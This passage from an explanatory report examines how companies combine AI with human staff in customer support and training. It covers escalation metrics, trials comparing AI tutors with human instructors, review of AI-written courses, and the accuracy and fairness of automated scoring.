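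AI can also struggle to judge emotion. In one study, an AI judge agreed with human reviewers on empathy and frustration only about 60% of the time, which may be little better than guessing for yes-or-no ratings. The study suggests that people may need to check emotionally delicate cases.

NatWest may also hand a customer over by directing them to a specialist phone line. Under the definition in *SCOPE*, giving out a phone number isn't an escalation. A customer whom the bank counts as correctly handed over could therefore still be on hold or have given up.

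Precision also depends on what share of customers in the test need a person. In a test with 500 conversations that need a person and 500 that don't, an agent that transfers 450 of the first group and 50 of the second has precision and recall of 90%. But it has also transferred 10% of the customers who didn't need a person. If these rates held among 10,000 real customers, of whom 9,200 don't need a person, the agent would make 720 necessary transfers and 920 unnecessary ones. Recall would still be 90%, but precision would fall to 44%. A company should ask for the mix of cases behind any precision figure before using it to plan staffing.

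The two kinds of error seldom cost the same. Suppose an unnecessary transfer costs $2.50 of a worker's time and a missed customer costs $50. The errors in the first example would then cost $4,200, including $4,000 for missed customers. A more cautious agent that transferred 780 of the 800 customers in need, along with 780 who didn't need a person, would have a precision of only 50%, but its errors would cost $2,950.

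Some benchmarks would nonetheless rank the cautious agent lower. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents ask for help at the right times, combines precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean. This discourages agents from asking about everything, but it weights both equally. The more expensive agent would score 0.90 and the cautious one 0.66. A company should choose its threshold using its own costs.

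Recall is hard to measure in live use because nobody labels the customers whom the agent failed to transfer. In the first example, there are 80 such customers in 9,200 conversations, so a random sample of 300 would contain only two or three. Reviewers will find more by focusing on customers who came back with the same problem or left partway through, but they also need a random sample to estimate the true rate.

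### Offering a visible route to a person

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March, and 87% said it was essential that companies using generative AI for support let them reach a person. Half said that AI made support easier. Those unwilling to use it most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds. In a September release, Gartner (2026) reported that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

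These are opinions, but experiments suggest something similar. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, had people choose between waiting for a person who would certainly solve their problem and starting at once with a chatbot that might fail and send them to a queue. The choice affected how long participants actually waited. They used the chatbot less than they would have if they had only wanted to save time, partly because they disliked uncertainty and partly because they disliked being transferred.

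More people chose the chatbot when it failed less often, when the wait for a person after a failure was shorter, or when they were shown average total waiting times. When waits were short, more people used a chatbot that admitted when it couldn't handle a request than one that always offered an answer. Using a model based on the experiments, not a real support team, the researchers estimate that changes like these could reduce staffing costs by up to 19.7% in moderately busy support centres. Moving customers up the queue after a chatbot fails makes everyone else wait longer.

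An offer of help can matter even when few people accept it. In *When Self-Service Backfires*, Kinch describes a field experiment she published with Buell (2025). A US credit union randomly divided more than 300 online loan applicants into three groups. One group heard nothing until the decision, one received text updates, and one received the same updates with a loan officer's phone number and an invitation to ask questions. Among approved applicants, the invitation raised the share who completed their loans from 64% to 80%. The updates alone had no benefit.

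Very few customers contacted the loan officer, so the invitation added little work. But each group had only about 100 applicants, so the real effect could be much smaller or larger than 16 points. The experiment involved online self-service, not a conversation with AI. In later laboratory studies, offering contact with a person helped when the service itself had caused the anxiety, but not when a stressful film clip had. Customers with a broken product or a missing payment would probably use the offer much more often than the loan applicants did.

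A company may be tempted to hide the route to a person if it judges its support department by containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching one. That rate rises whether a customer gets an answer or gives up. To test the effect of a visible route, a company could show half its customers a button for reaching a person from the start and the other half the same button after one failed answer. It should then compare total staff time and repeat contact rates, because a customer who gives up on the chat may phone the next day.

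## Combining AI tutors with human instructors

In customer support, a person mostly catches the AI's mistakes or takes over when it gets stuck. In training, an instructor may also teach better than the AI tutor, or teach better with its help, so a company has to decide how to divide the teaching between them. Several trials since 2022 have randomly assigned learners to AI tutors, human instructors or a combination of the two. Most involved medical students or school pupils, so employers can rely on some findings more than others.

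### Four ways to share the teaching

Suppose a new support worker is practising on a simulated complaint about a late parcel. She apologises to the angry customer but doesn't say when the parcel will arrive.

If the AI tutor works alone, it points out the missing date and asks her to try again. An instructor chooses the exercises beforehand and reads a sample of sessions afterwards. This takes little time, but the instructor has to work out from logs and scores which trainees need more help than the tutor gives.

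Under prior approval, the AI tutor drafts the comment and a human tutor sends, edits or replaces it. The human tutor has to read the exchange, judge whether the draft suits this trainee, and decide within seconds because the trainee is waiting.

An instructor can also teach from the AI's measurements. The software reports that the trainee gave no date and interrupted the customer twice, and the instructor decides what to tell her or lets her carry on. This arrangement requires the most from the instructor, who must be present, understand the measurements and know how to teach.

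In the last arrangement, the instructor runs the session and can ask the AI for suggested comments. The instructor has to notice when a suggestion would help and recognise a bad one. When the instructor speaks without asking for a suggestion, the AI doesn't check what they say.

These arrangements differ a lot in how much staff time they take. In an invented example, 20 trainees each complete ten practice rounds of ten minutes. An instructor who sits in on every round, using the AI's measurements or suggestions, spends about 33 hours. If the AI tutor drafts 12 comments a round and a person takes 20 seconds to approve each one, approval takes about 13 hours. Reading one round in ten afterwards, at ten minutes each, takes just over three hours. The arrangements that take more time are therefore worth using only if trainees learn noticeably more from them.

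### The McGill trial

A trial at McGill University in Montreal comes closest to separating the effect of a human voice from that of human judgement. Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues randomly assigned 88 medical students to three kinds of feedback on simulated brain surgery, and published the results in August 2025 as *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*. The results cover 87 students because one student's session had technical problems.

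Each student used two instruments to remove a virtual tumour while trying not to cause bleeding or damage healthy tissue. Every 0.2 seconds, the AI assessed the risks of bleeding and tissue damage, the force on each instrument and the distance between the instrument tips. It flagged an error when a student stayed more than one standard deviation from an expert benchmark for more than a second. It also gave an overall score from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

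The students did six five-minute practice runs and received feedback only on the second through fifth. They then performed a realistic 13-minute operation without feedback, which tested whether the skill carried over to a harder task.

The AI's error alerts triggered the feedback in all three groups. In the computer-voice group, the AI gave the student spoken corrections. In the script group, a neurosurgery resident (a doctor training in that specialty) stood beside the student and read out the AI's exact words. In the adapting group, a resident saw the same alerts but chose what to say.

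The script and computer-voice groups heard the same words, so a difference between their results shows the effect of having a person deliver the feedback. Instructors in the script and adapting groups had the same information, so a difference between those groups shows the effect of letting the instructor use judgement. A simpler trial that compared only the computer voice with the adapting instructor could not have separated the two effects.

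On the fifth practice run, the script group scored 0.23 points higher than the computer-voice group (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.41), and the adapting group scored 0.26 higher than the computer-voice group (0.09 to 0.43). Human delivery could therefore account for most of the benefit while students were receiving feedback. On the realistic operation, the adapting group scored 0.20 higher than the computer-voice group (0.06 to 0.34) and 0.18 higher than the script group (0.03 to 0.32). The script group scored only 0.03 higher than the computer-voice group, a difference that was not statistically significant. So judgement, and not just a human voice, seems to have helped students once the feedback stopped.

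Judging from the reported confidence intervals, 0.20 points is about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for 90 minutes of training. All three groups still scored below zero on the realistic operation, which is on the novice side of the scale.

*Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*, an accompanying commentary by Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman, overstates the value of the human voice. It concludes that "delivery matters" and says the script group also did better than the computer-voice group on the realistic task. The trial showed this advantage on the fifth practice run but not on the realistic task.

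The finding about judgement is fragile. One resident taught the whole adapting group and two others taught the script group, so he may simply have been a better teacher. The trial could have separated the teacher's effect from the method's if each resident had read the script to some students and adapted it for others. The difference between the two groups also only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.049).

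Students did the sixth practice run without feedback, and the three groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, although the adapting group had lower bleeding and injury risk than the computer-voice group. Giglio and colleagues suggest that the students were tired, but the difference reappeared in the realistic operation, which came even later.

The adapting group also reported more negative feelings afterwards, such as frustration and fear, than the computer-voice group, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, and found the material more mentally demanding. This may have helped the students learn, but a company that judges its courses by trainees' satisfaction could reject personal instruction even though the students learned more from it.

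### Earlier trials in which AI matched or beat instructors

Two earlier trials from the same laboratory were more favourable to AI. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022) compared an AI tutor with instructors who taught 24 of the trial's 70 students remotely during the pandemic. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) tested 97 students and had the instructors teach in person.

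The table compares AI teaching with human teaching in each trial. The first two results columns use the machine's score. The last column gives ratings by experts who did not know how each student had learned.

| Trial and type of human instruction | Fifth practice run | Realistic operation | Expert rating out of 7, AI v human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazlollahi and colleagues: remote, scripted, without the AI's measurements | AI ahead by 0.76 | AI ahead by 0.53 | 4.63 v 4.40, not significant |
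| Yilmaz and colleagues: in person, without the AI's measurements | AI ahead by 0.33 | AI ahead by 0.03, not significant | 4.30 v 4.11, not significant |
| Giglio and colleagues: in person, reading the AI's words | Human ahead by 0.23 | Human ahead by 0.03, not significant | None |
| Giglio and colleagues: in person, adapting the AI's findings | Human ahead by 0.26 | Human ahead by 0.20 | None |

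Differences in how the humans taught probably explain much of this pattern. The remote instructors watched a screen, followed a debriefing script and chose advice from a list. Their students' machine scores were no better than those of students who received no feedback. The instructors in the 2024 trial could talk to students during the task and demonstrate techniques, but they couldn't see the AI's measurements. Only the 2025 instructors could see them, and one of those instructors was also free to use them as he liked.

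The AI tutor also changed in 2025, when it no longer showed students short videos of their own errors after each practice run, as it had in 2024. Students taught by AI scored −0.23 on the realistic operation in 2024 and −0.35 in 2025. They were different students on slightly different schedules, but part of the adapting instructor's advantage may have come from being compared with a weaker AI tutor. The 2025 trial also had no group taught by an instructor without the AI's measurements, so it can't show directly how much those measurements helped.

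The result also depends on which outcome is measured. In the 2022 trial, the AI tutor had a large lead in the machine's score but a nonsignificant lead of 0.23 points out of seven in the experts' ratings. The AI tutor coached students on measures similar to those in the score, while the instructors didn't know which measures the machine used. That can't be the whole explanation, because students also improved on eight of 16 measures that the tutor had not coached. However, Giglio and colleagues cite a separate study in which an AI-based curriculum made some measures of efficiency worse.

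The experts' ratings are not a perfect standard either. In Yilmaz and colleagues' trial, the two raters agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Even so, the raters, who didn't know which group each student was in, also saw an advantage for AI in controlling bleeding. Their average rating for that skill was 4.9 for the AI-taught group and 3.69 for the instructor-taught group, a significant difference.

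### What the 2026 meta-analyses add

The two meta-analyses that appeared in 2026 pooled the results of trials that differed in what they tested, which makes the pooled results less useful.

*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in the machine's score between the two methods across three trials. The average favoured AI by 0.25 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.76). But chance could explain only about 3% of the variation between trials (I² = 97%). When the researchers left out the 2022 trial of remote instruction, the average difference fell to zero.

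They also found a small advantage for AI in expert ratings, 0.20 points out of seven. Almost 80% of the weight behind this figure came from a 2019 pilot study in Taiwan, which they judged to have a high risk of bias. They describe that study as adding a course with both expert teaching and AI assistance to the normal curriculum, so it supports combining the two more than replacing the expert. They also say the AI in the 2025 McGill trial produced a report after the operation, but it actually alerted the instructor during the operation.

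*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed three trials with 281 students and also found no significant difference in technical skill between AI coaching and human instruction, although heterogeneity was very high for the machine's score (I² = 99%). The review counts the McGill residents who read out the AI's script as the human instructors and excludes the instructor who adapted the feedback. It therefore can't show whether an instructor who uses judgement teaches better than AI.

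The review adds a 2025 trial by Sun and colleagues, in which experts rated AI-taught students at 3.90 and instructor-taught students at 4.20, again without a significant difference. Shah and colleagues warn that none of these results show that the two methods are equally effective. A company choosing between an AI tutor and an instructor would learn more from the trial closest to its own arrangement than from either average.

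### Prior approval in school mathematics

Support workers learn mostly through conversation, so the LearnLM trial is closer to their training than a surgical simulator that measures hand movements. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested prior approval with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. LearnLM was Google's language model for teaching, and Eedi runs the online maths platform the pupils used, so both organisations had an interest in the result.

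The trial randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a pre-written hint when they got the first question in a unit wrong. The other 74 got a chat session instead. For each session, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM with a human tutor who approved, edited or replaced every message. The same 17 qualified teachers did both jobs, and pupils saw the same screen either way.

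| Outcome | Hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Solved the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most because pupils had to solve a new problem on a new topic without help. LearnLM with approval was 5.5 percentage points ahead of human tutors alone, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers put the probability that it was really better at 93.6%. This is good evidence that supervised AI was not much worse than a qualified teacher, but weaker evidence that it was better.

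Human tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed, usually to remove an emoji. Of the edits, 44.3% changed the pace of the conversation. LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain their reasoning after they had found the answer and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone, for example by greeting a pupil whom the tutor had helped before.

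The researchers found only five factual errors, compared with about 410 edits for pace. But they reviewed just the messages that tutors had edited or rewritten, so the true number could be higher if tutors approved some errors without noticing. The approval rate is similarly limited as a measure of quality because it depends on how carefully tutors read the drafts.

The trial had no group in which pupils received LearnLM's messages without approval, so it didn't measure what supervision added. The tutors' edits may have kept bored pupils working, made no difference to learning, or even cut short some questions that would have helped. The 66.2% is the joint result of LearnLM and the person checking it, so a company can't use it as evidence for either one alone.

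An employer could test this without much risk. Human tutors would continue to correct every factual error and harmful message. When they wanted to change only the pace or tone, the platform would record the edit but send the AI's original draft in a random half of cases. If trainees did equally well on the next exercise with either version, the employer could have tutors review pace and tone after messages are sent instead of before.

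It is also unclear whether prior approval saves time. In a survey, 82.4% of the tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was that it let them support several pupils at once. But tutors switched between supervising LearnLM and teaching alone during the same lessons, so the trial couldn't measure how many more pupils each tutor could handle with LearnLM. Some tutors also said they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM. If they used these when teaching alone, the trial understated the difference between the two methods.

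### When the AI advises the tutor

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the reverse arrangement. A human tutor ran an online maths session and could press a button to see three AI-suggested replies, then use, edit or ignore them. The trial randomly assigned 783 tutors in a US programme, who taught more than 1,000 pupils.

Giving tutors access to the tool raised the share of sessions in which pupils passed a short final test from 62% to 66%. Among lower-rated tutors, the share rose from 56% to 65%, roughly the level of higher-rated tutors without the tool. Tutors with access asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and gave generic praise less often. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year. The trial does not show how well tutors would teach if they later lost access.

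The tutors didn't use the tool in most sessions. The researchers estimated that using it in a session raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points, while having access to it raised the rate by four. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that tutors used it in about three sessions in ten. An employer that gives its instructors such a tool should therefore record how often they use it. Low use may reflect problems with the tool rather than stubbornness, since some tutors said in interviews that its suggestions were too advanced for their pupils and needed simplifying.

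Suggestions make most sense when the instructor knows the work but has little teaching experience, as when a senior support worker trains new colleagues. They protect less against the instructor's own mistakes than prior approval does.

### Coaching sales staff

Field experiments on sales coaching are closer to ordinary workplace conditions. In *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents*, Luo, Qin and colleagues (2021) compared AI coaches with human managers in a series of randomised experiments with sales staff. These AI coaches analyse employees' conversations with customers and give feedback on them.

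The extra benefit of AI over human managers was greatest for middle-ranked staff and smaller for those at the bottom and the top. The researchers' summary for managers, *Coaching Sales Agents* (2020), advises companies to tailor AI coaching to particular groups. It also reports that a combination of AI and human coaches made staff more productive.

The weakest sales staff gained less from AI coaching than the middle group, whereas in the maths trial the weakest tutors gained the most from AI suggestions. The amount of feedback might explain the difference. According to the American Marketing Association's *JM Webinar Maximizing the Effectiveness of AI Coaches for Sales Agents*, AI coaches can overload trainees and lack the empathy to connect with them. A maths tutor got only three possible replies to one message, while a struggling salesperson who receives a detailed analysis of a whole call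 may not know which fault to work on first.

If so, the useful human contribution is to choose what the trainee works on. A manager could read the AI's list of eight faults and ask the trainee to work on one in the next call. The McGill resident who adapted the AI's alerts was free to do something similar.

These are the only trials here with paid employees whose performance mattered to the business. But sales performance is easier to measure than support, where a quick and friendly answer can still be wrong. The experiments also predate today's language models, which can explain a mistake in plain words and answer questions about it. The way the benefit differs between weaker and stronger staff may have changed, so a company should measure the effect on its own weakest and strongest staff separately instead of relying on an average.

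### Practice with simulated customers

A simulated customer lets a trainee make mistakes without harming anyone. She can handle the same complaint five times and practise rare problems, such as an account takeover, that she might not meet in her first six months. Cresta, which sells a training simulator, argues that role-play with managers is hard to repeat consistently and that scripted exercises soon become outdated. It builds its simulated customers from real customer conversations.

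Those are reasonable grounds to try the method, but they aren't evidence that trainees later do better with real customers. Published trials with support workers are hard to find, so for now a company has to rely on evidence from related settings.

Simulated customers may be too easy to deal with. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o was more polite than real customers and gave more information in each message. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in *ConvApparel*, call this kind of difference a "realism gap" and introduce a set of human conversations with AI for measuring it. They want to improve chatbots, but the gap also matters for trainees. A trainee who practises only on customers who volunteer their order number won't learn how to get it from a frustrated customer who leaves it out.

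A simulated customer can also reward the wrong behaviour. If it calms down after any apology, trainees will learn to apologise instead of solving the problem. An instructor should test each exercise with a deliberately poor answer, such as three apologies and no solution, and change the exercise if the customer ends up satisfied. The instructor can also play the customer in a few rounds, particularly those about bereavement or debt, where a trainee needs a person to tell her how her reply sounds.

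In the McGill study, the script group was well ahead of the computer-voice group while students were receiving feedback, but the lead almost disappeared on the realistic operation. A trainee may likewise do well with a simulated customer while the AI tutor prompts her, then struggle without its help. Her last few practice rounds should therefore have no prompts, and an instructor should watch her first real conversations and be able to take over.

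### How far the results apply to employees

Some of the findings probably apply to most learners. Pupils corrected a mistake far more often after a chat about it than after a pre-written hint, whether a human tutor or a supervised AI led the chat. People also helped with pacing, and this probably isn't limited to maths lessons, since an adult who has understood a refund rule will also get annoyed by repeated questions about it.

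The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. An AI tutor gets unusually good information from schoolwork and surgical simulators. LearnLM received each question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind it. The surgical system could compare every movement with an expert's. When a trainee handles a complaint about a late parcel, software can check whether she looked up the order and gave a delivery date, but it has no comparable standard for judging her tact. An instructor's judgement is probably more valuable for skills that the AI can't measure well.

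Employees also differ from the medical students, who were beginners and volunteers, most of them interested in surgery. Beginners tend to improve quickly, while employees may have years of habits to change and may be required to attend. Employees may also hide their difficulties if the instructor reports to their manager, which would leave the instructor with less information than the McGill residents had.

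The instructors' qualifications also matter. LearnLM's supervisors were qualified teachers, and the McGill instructors were surgeons in training whom a senior doctor had judged competent to teach. A company that gives the same job to whichever support worker is free can't assume that approval will work as well.

The surgical results all come from a single session, and the most demanding test of LearnLM was on the next maths unit. Employers pay for training that workers will remember, but neither set of results shows what learners remembered a month later.

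Given this evidence, a support department could reasonably let an AI tutor work alone on routine procedures with answers that software can check, such as finding an order or applying the return rule. It could reserve its instructors for difficult conversations and give them the AI's measurements. Prior approval by instructors makes sense for a new tutor or new material, until a sample of sessions shows that their edits make little difference.

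The company should then test its choice on real work, for example by randomly assigning trainees to two arrangements and comparing their repeat contact rates after a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as McGill's 0.7 standard deviations, it would need about 33 trainees per group. It would need about 64 per group for an effect of 0.5 and nearly 400 for an effect of 0.2. A department that trains 40 people a year could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. To detect a smaller one, it would have to combine several years of intakes or run the test jointly with other departments.

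## Checking training content and deciding who is competent

An AI tutor can teach a wrong rule well, and a trainee who learns that rule will pass any test built from the same material. So a company has to check a course before trainees see it, and check their test scores before acting on them.

### How one wrong lesson spreads

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days but trains 200 support workers with an AI-written lesson that gives the limit as 90. Each worker handles ten return requests a week, and 5% of those requests come between day 31 and day 90. Together they give about 100 wrong answers a week. If only one worker misremembered the rule, she would give one wrong answer every two weeks, and a colleague would probably correct her. But when the lesson is wrong, her colleagues believe the same thing, and so do her reviewers if they took the same course.

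The test may not reveal the mistake either. If the AI wrote the quiz and the marking scheme from the same draft, trainees who answer "90 days" get full marks and those who give the real rule lose marks. High scores then show only that the test matches the course. To correct everyone afterwards, the company needs a record of who took which version.

### Approving an AI-written course

The procedure below rests mostly on reasoning, because trials of ways to approve workplace courses are hard to find.

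1. **Trace each rule to its source.** Someone lists every statement that tells a worker what to do and links it to a clause in the current policy, not to a summary or an older course. A statement without a source comes out until the policy's owner confirms it. The same person then goes through the policy clause by clause to see what the course leaves out, since a fluent summary can easily drop an exception.
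2. **Have a subject expert test it.** Reading a plausible lesson invites agreement. The expert should instead write cases at the edge of each rule, such as a return on day 30, a return on day 31 and a gift without a receipt. She settles them from the policy before opening the course, then puts them to the AI tutor and the quiz.
3. **Try it on learners.** They should answer new cases and explain each rule in their own words. If one learner in ten would misread a sentence, a trial with 20 learners has about an 88% chance of including at least one who does (1 − 0.9²⁰).
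4. **Recheck it when the policy changes.** The links from the first step show which lessons, quiz questions, marking schemes and simulated customers need correcting. People who have already taken the course need the correction too.

NatWest's work on its customer-facing agent is a useful model for the second step. Atreya and colleagues had the bank's experts test the agent over three rounds, with yes-or-no ratings and written comments. The team fixed weaknesses that simulated attacks had exposed, then replayed the same attacks. Similarly, a training department can keep its expert's cases and rerun them after every correction.

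Approval covers only fixed text. An AI tutor that writes its explanations during a session can stray from the approved lesson, so an instructor still has to read a sample of sessions. The company should also rerun the expert's cases when the tutor's model changes.

### The 2023 McGill study

A course can do harm even when all its content is correct. Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) re-examined 46 medical students from the laboratory's 2022 trial in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*. An AI tutor had taught 23 of them, and the other 23 had practised without feedback. The researchers used 14 neurosurgeons as the standard of expert performance.

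An algorithm chose what to teach by searching 270 measures of simulated surgery for those closely associated with expertise. It picked four: the bleeding rate, the maximum force and maximum acceleration of the non-dominant hand, and the distance between the instrument tips. The AI-taught students reached the expert standard on these measures.

But 52 other measures also changed significantly between the AI-taught students' first and fifth attempts, with no significant change in the control group. Some changes were improvements, such as less damage to healthy tissue, but by the end the AI-taught students' dominant hands moved more slowly than the control group's and were further from the experts' range. They also removed the tumour more slowly. The tutor's advice after each attempt pushed them in only one direction, such as towards less force or less acceleration, so they may have become more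 cautious in everything they did.

The figure of 52 is inexact because the researchers tested 180 measures without correcting for the number of tests, and many of the measures overlap. About nine would reach significance by chance even if nothing had changed. A significant change in one small group but not in another also doesn't prove that the groups differ. The findings on tissue damage, hand speed and tumour removal are firmer, because the researchers compared the two groups directly on those measures.

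It is also debatable how much the slower movement mattered, because experts who didn't know which group a student was in rated the AI-taught students higher for economy of movement. The study had few students and used an older kind of AI, so it is best read as an early warning.

Fazlollahi and colleagues conclude that subject experts should weigh the gains and losses before accepting an AI-based curriculum. That seems right, because an algorithm can find what separates experts from beginners, but people have to decide how much speed to give up for safety. Support departments face the same kind of choice. If an AI tutor coaches trainees to apologise and finish quickly, their scores for both may rise while more customers return with the same problem.

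Someone who knows the work should therefore choose the targets and, before the trial, name a few problems the course might make worse, such as repeat contacts, wrongful refusals and skipped identity checks. It is much easier to tell a real change from chance with three measures named in advance than in a search through 180.

### How automated scoring works

AI can score a written answer by comparing it with a marking scheme. For a role-play, a language model usually reads the transcript and scores each skill separately. Speech recognition must first turn a recorded call into text, and its mistakes can affect the score.

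*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system that tests collaboration. A person works on a group task with AI teammates, and a language model rates each of the person's messages from 1 to 4 or marks it as showing no evidence of the skill. The model rates each message 20 times. If any run finds no evidence, the message gets no rating. Otherwise, it gets the most common rating. A statistical model fitted to human ratings combines the results into a score for the conversation.

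This can work only if the conversation brings out the skill. A trainee whose simulated customer stays calm doesn't show whether she can handle an angry one. Globerson and colleagues therefore had one model play all the teammates and steer the conversation, for example by starting a disagreement and keeping it going. With steering, 85% of conversations contained enough evidence to score conflict resolution, significantly more than when the teammates acted independently. Telling participants to focus on the skill made no significant difference.

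That still leaves 15% of conversations without a score. A company should give the trainees in those conversations another exercise and not count the missing score as a fail.

### Agreement with human raters

Two raters who pass nearly everyone will agree most of the time, even if neither is paying attention. Researchers therefore often report kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In Globerson and colleagues' collaboration test, the kappa between two human experts was only 0.45 to 0.64, and the AI agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. All the participants were native English speakers aged 18 to 25 in the United States.

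*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) studied clinicians' conversations with patients, which are closer to support work. GPT-5.4 rated the conversations from transcripts alone, while the human raters had either played the patient or could watch a recording. The model's agreement with the human consensus was 0.746 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Individual human raters, each compared with the others, ranged from 0.596 to 0.780. The researchers chose the model from ten set-ups using the same human ratings, so its score is probably slightly too high.

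The overall figure also combines very different results. The model's correlation with human ratings was 0.799 for empowering the patient and 0.670 for empathy, but only 0.426 for being explicit. A support department might find the model similarly weak at scoring whether staff tell a customer plainly that the answer is no.

Findings differ on how well AI judges empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that experts' median agreement on one empathy scale was 0.53, while agreement for three AI models ranged from 0.29 to 0.55, depending on the model and its instructions. At NatWest, automated and human ratings agreed in 79–92% of cases on factual accuracy, compliance and similar criteria, but much less often on empathy. In the Alibaba study, however, Wang and colleagues found a 95% match on empathy in 500 support chats, with a kappa of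 0.88.

The definition of empathy may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues used a three-level scale and gave the human raters the same rules and worked examples as the model. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), AI and people agreed least on the two aspects of empathy that people also found hardest to agree on. A company should therefore first check whether its own instructors agree with each other. If they don't, it needs a clearer marking scheme before it can judge the AI.

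The same applies to written work that calls for judgement. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compared AI scores for workplace documents with those of trained raters. Agreement was worse than chance (kappa was −0.40 with one set of raters and −0.21 with the other), and the AI scored more generously. The human raters also agreed little with each other (kappa 0.21), so their scores were a poor standard for judging the AI.

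### Differences by language, accent and disability

An AI scorer can agree well with human scorers on average and still treat some trainees differently. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. The researchers, who work for Observe.AI, a company in this field, changed details that shouldn't affect a support worker's score, such as her name, cues to her ethnicity, a neutral mention of a screen reader or stutter, or how strongly she expressed sympathy. They then asked the model the same yes-or-no questions about her performance.

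Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the answers changed, depending on the model. Information about past performance had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4% of answers. Instructions to be fair helped only modestly. These rates show inconsistency, but because an answer can change in either direction, they alone don't show which group loses. Employers can partly fix the problem at low cost by using software to remove the trainee's name, role and earlier scores before the transcript goes to the model.

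Scoring differences between first-language groups are harder to remove. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, had a model score 12,100 English-test essays by speakers of 11 languages. Official raters had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. The model put 51.7% of the low-band essays by speakers of European languages in a higher band, compared with 34.0% of those by speakers of East Asian languages. An imbalance of languages in the training essays didn't explain the gap, but Gayed can't tell whether it reflects bias or real differences in quality within the broad bands.

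Speech adds another source of error. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) studies automated scoring of 90-second role-plays about part-time jobs. The correlation between automated and human scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 across speakers' first languages, but each language group had only four to 20 speakers, so chance could account for much of that range. Speech recognition was also less accurate for less proficient speakers with strong accents.

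Coaching may also vary with accent. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that some speech models gave slightly less helpful advice to people with certain accents, particularly Eastern European ones, but were no ruder to them.

Few employers have enough trainees to find such differences by comparing pass rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting that competent trainees wrongly fail 10% of the time in one group and 5% in another, a company would need about 435 of them in each group. Paired tests need far fewer people. Speakers with different accents can read the same role-play aloud, and an instructor can correct the automatic transcript by hand to see whether the score changes. Trainees with speech disabilities should take part in these tests, because adding a written mention of a stutter doesn't show how the software handles stuttered speech.

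### Why average agreement can mislead near the pass mark

In Gayed's study, the model put 77.8% of essays in the right band and 99.98% within one band of it. If an employer had set the pass mark between low and medium, the model would have made the right pass-or-fail decision for 93.1% of the essays. But it would also have passed 564 of the 1,330 low-band essays, or 42.4%. These errors have little effect on the average because low-band essays make up only 11% of the total.

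Small scoring errors change a result only when a trainee is close to the pass mark. In Hasan and colleagues' validation, the AI's scores differed from the human consensus by 0.106 on average. In their later study, participants with previous communication training scored only 0.042 higher than those without it. Scoring errors of about 0.1 partly cancel out when researchers compare groups, but they can easily change one person's result.

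Scoring errors also partly cancel out across the items in a long test. In a creativity test by Globerson and colleagues, AI and human scores had a kappa of 0.66 for single items and a correlation of 0.88 for total scores. These are different statistics, so the comparison is rough. But if a trainee must pass a particular item, such as checking a customer's identity, a reliable total doesn't ensure that the item was scored correctly.

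A company that validates an AI scorer on 100 random trainees may have only ten who aren't competent. If the AI passes one of them, the true rate at which it passes incompetent trainees could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The company should add weak and borderline performances to the sample, have two instructors score them without seeing the AI's marks, and report the errors for competent and incompetent trainees separately. It should also repeat the check after a model update, since Gayed cites work by Pack and colleagues in which agreement with human raters declined between two dates.

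### A thousand trainees

Suppose 1,000 trainees take a test and 100 of them are not competent. The AI passes 10% of those 100 and fails 5% of the 900 who are competent.

| | AI passes | AI fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Not competent | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

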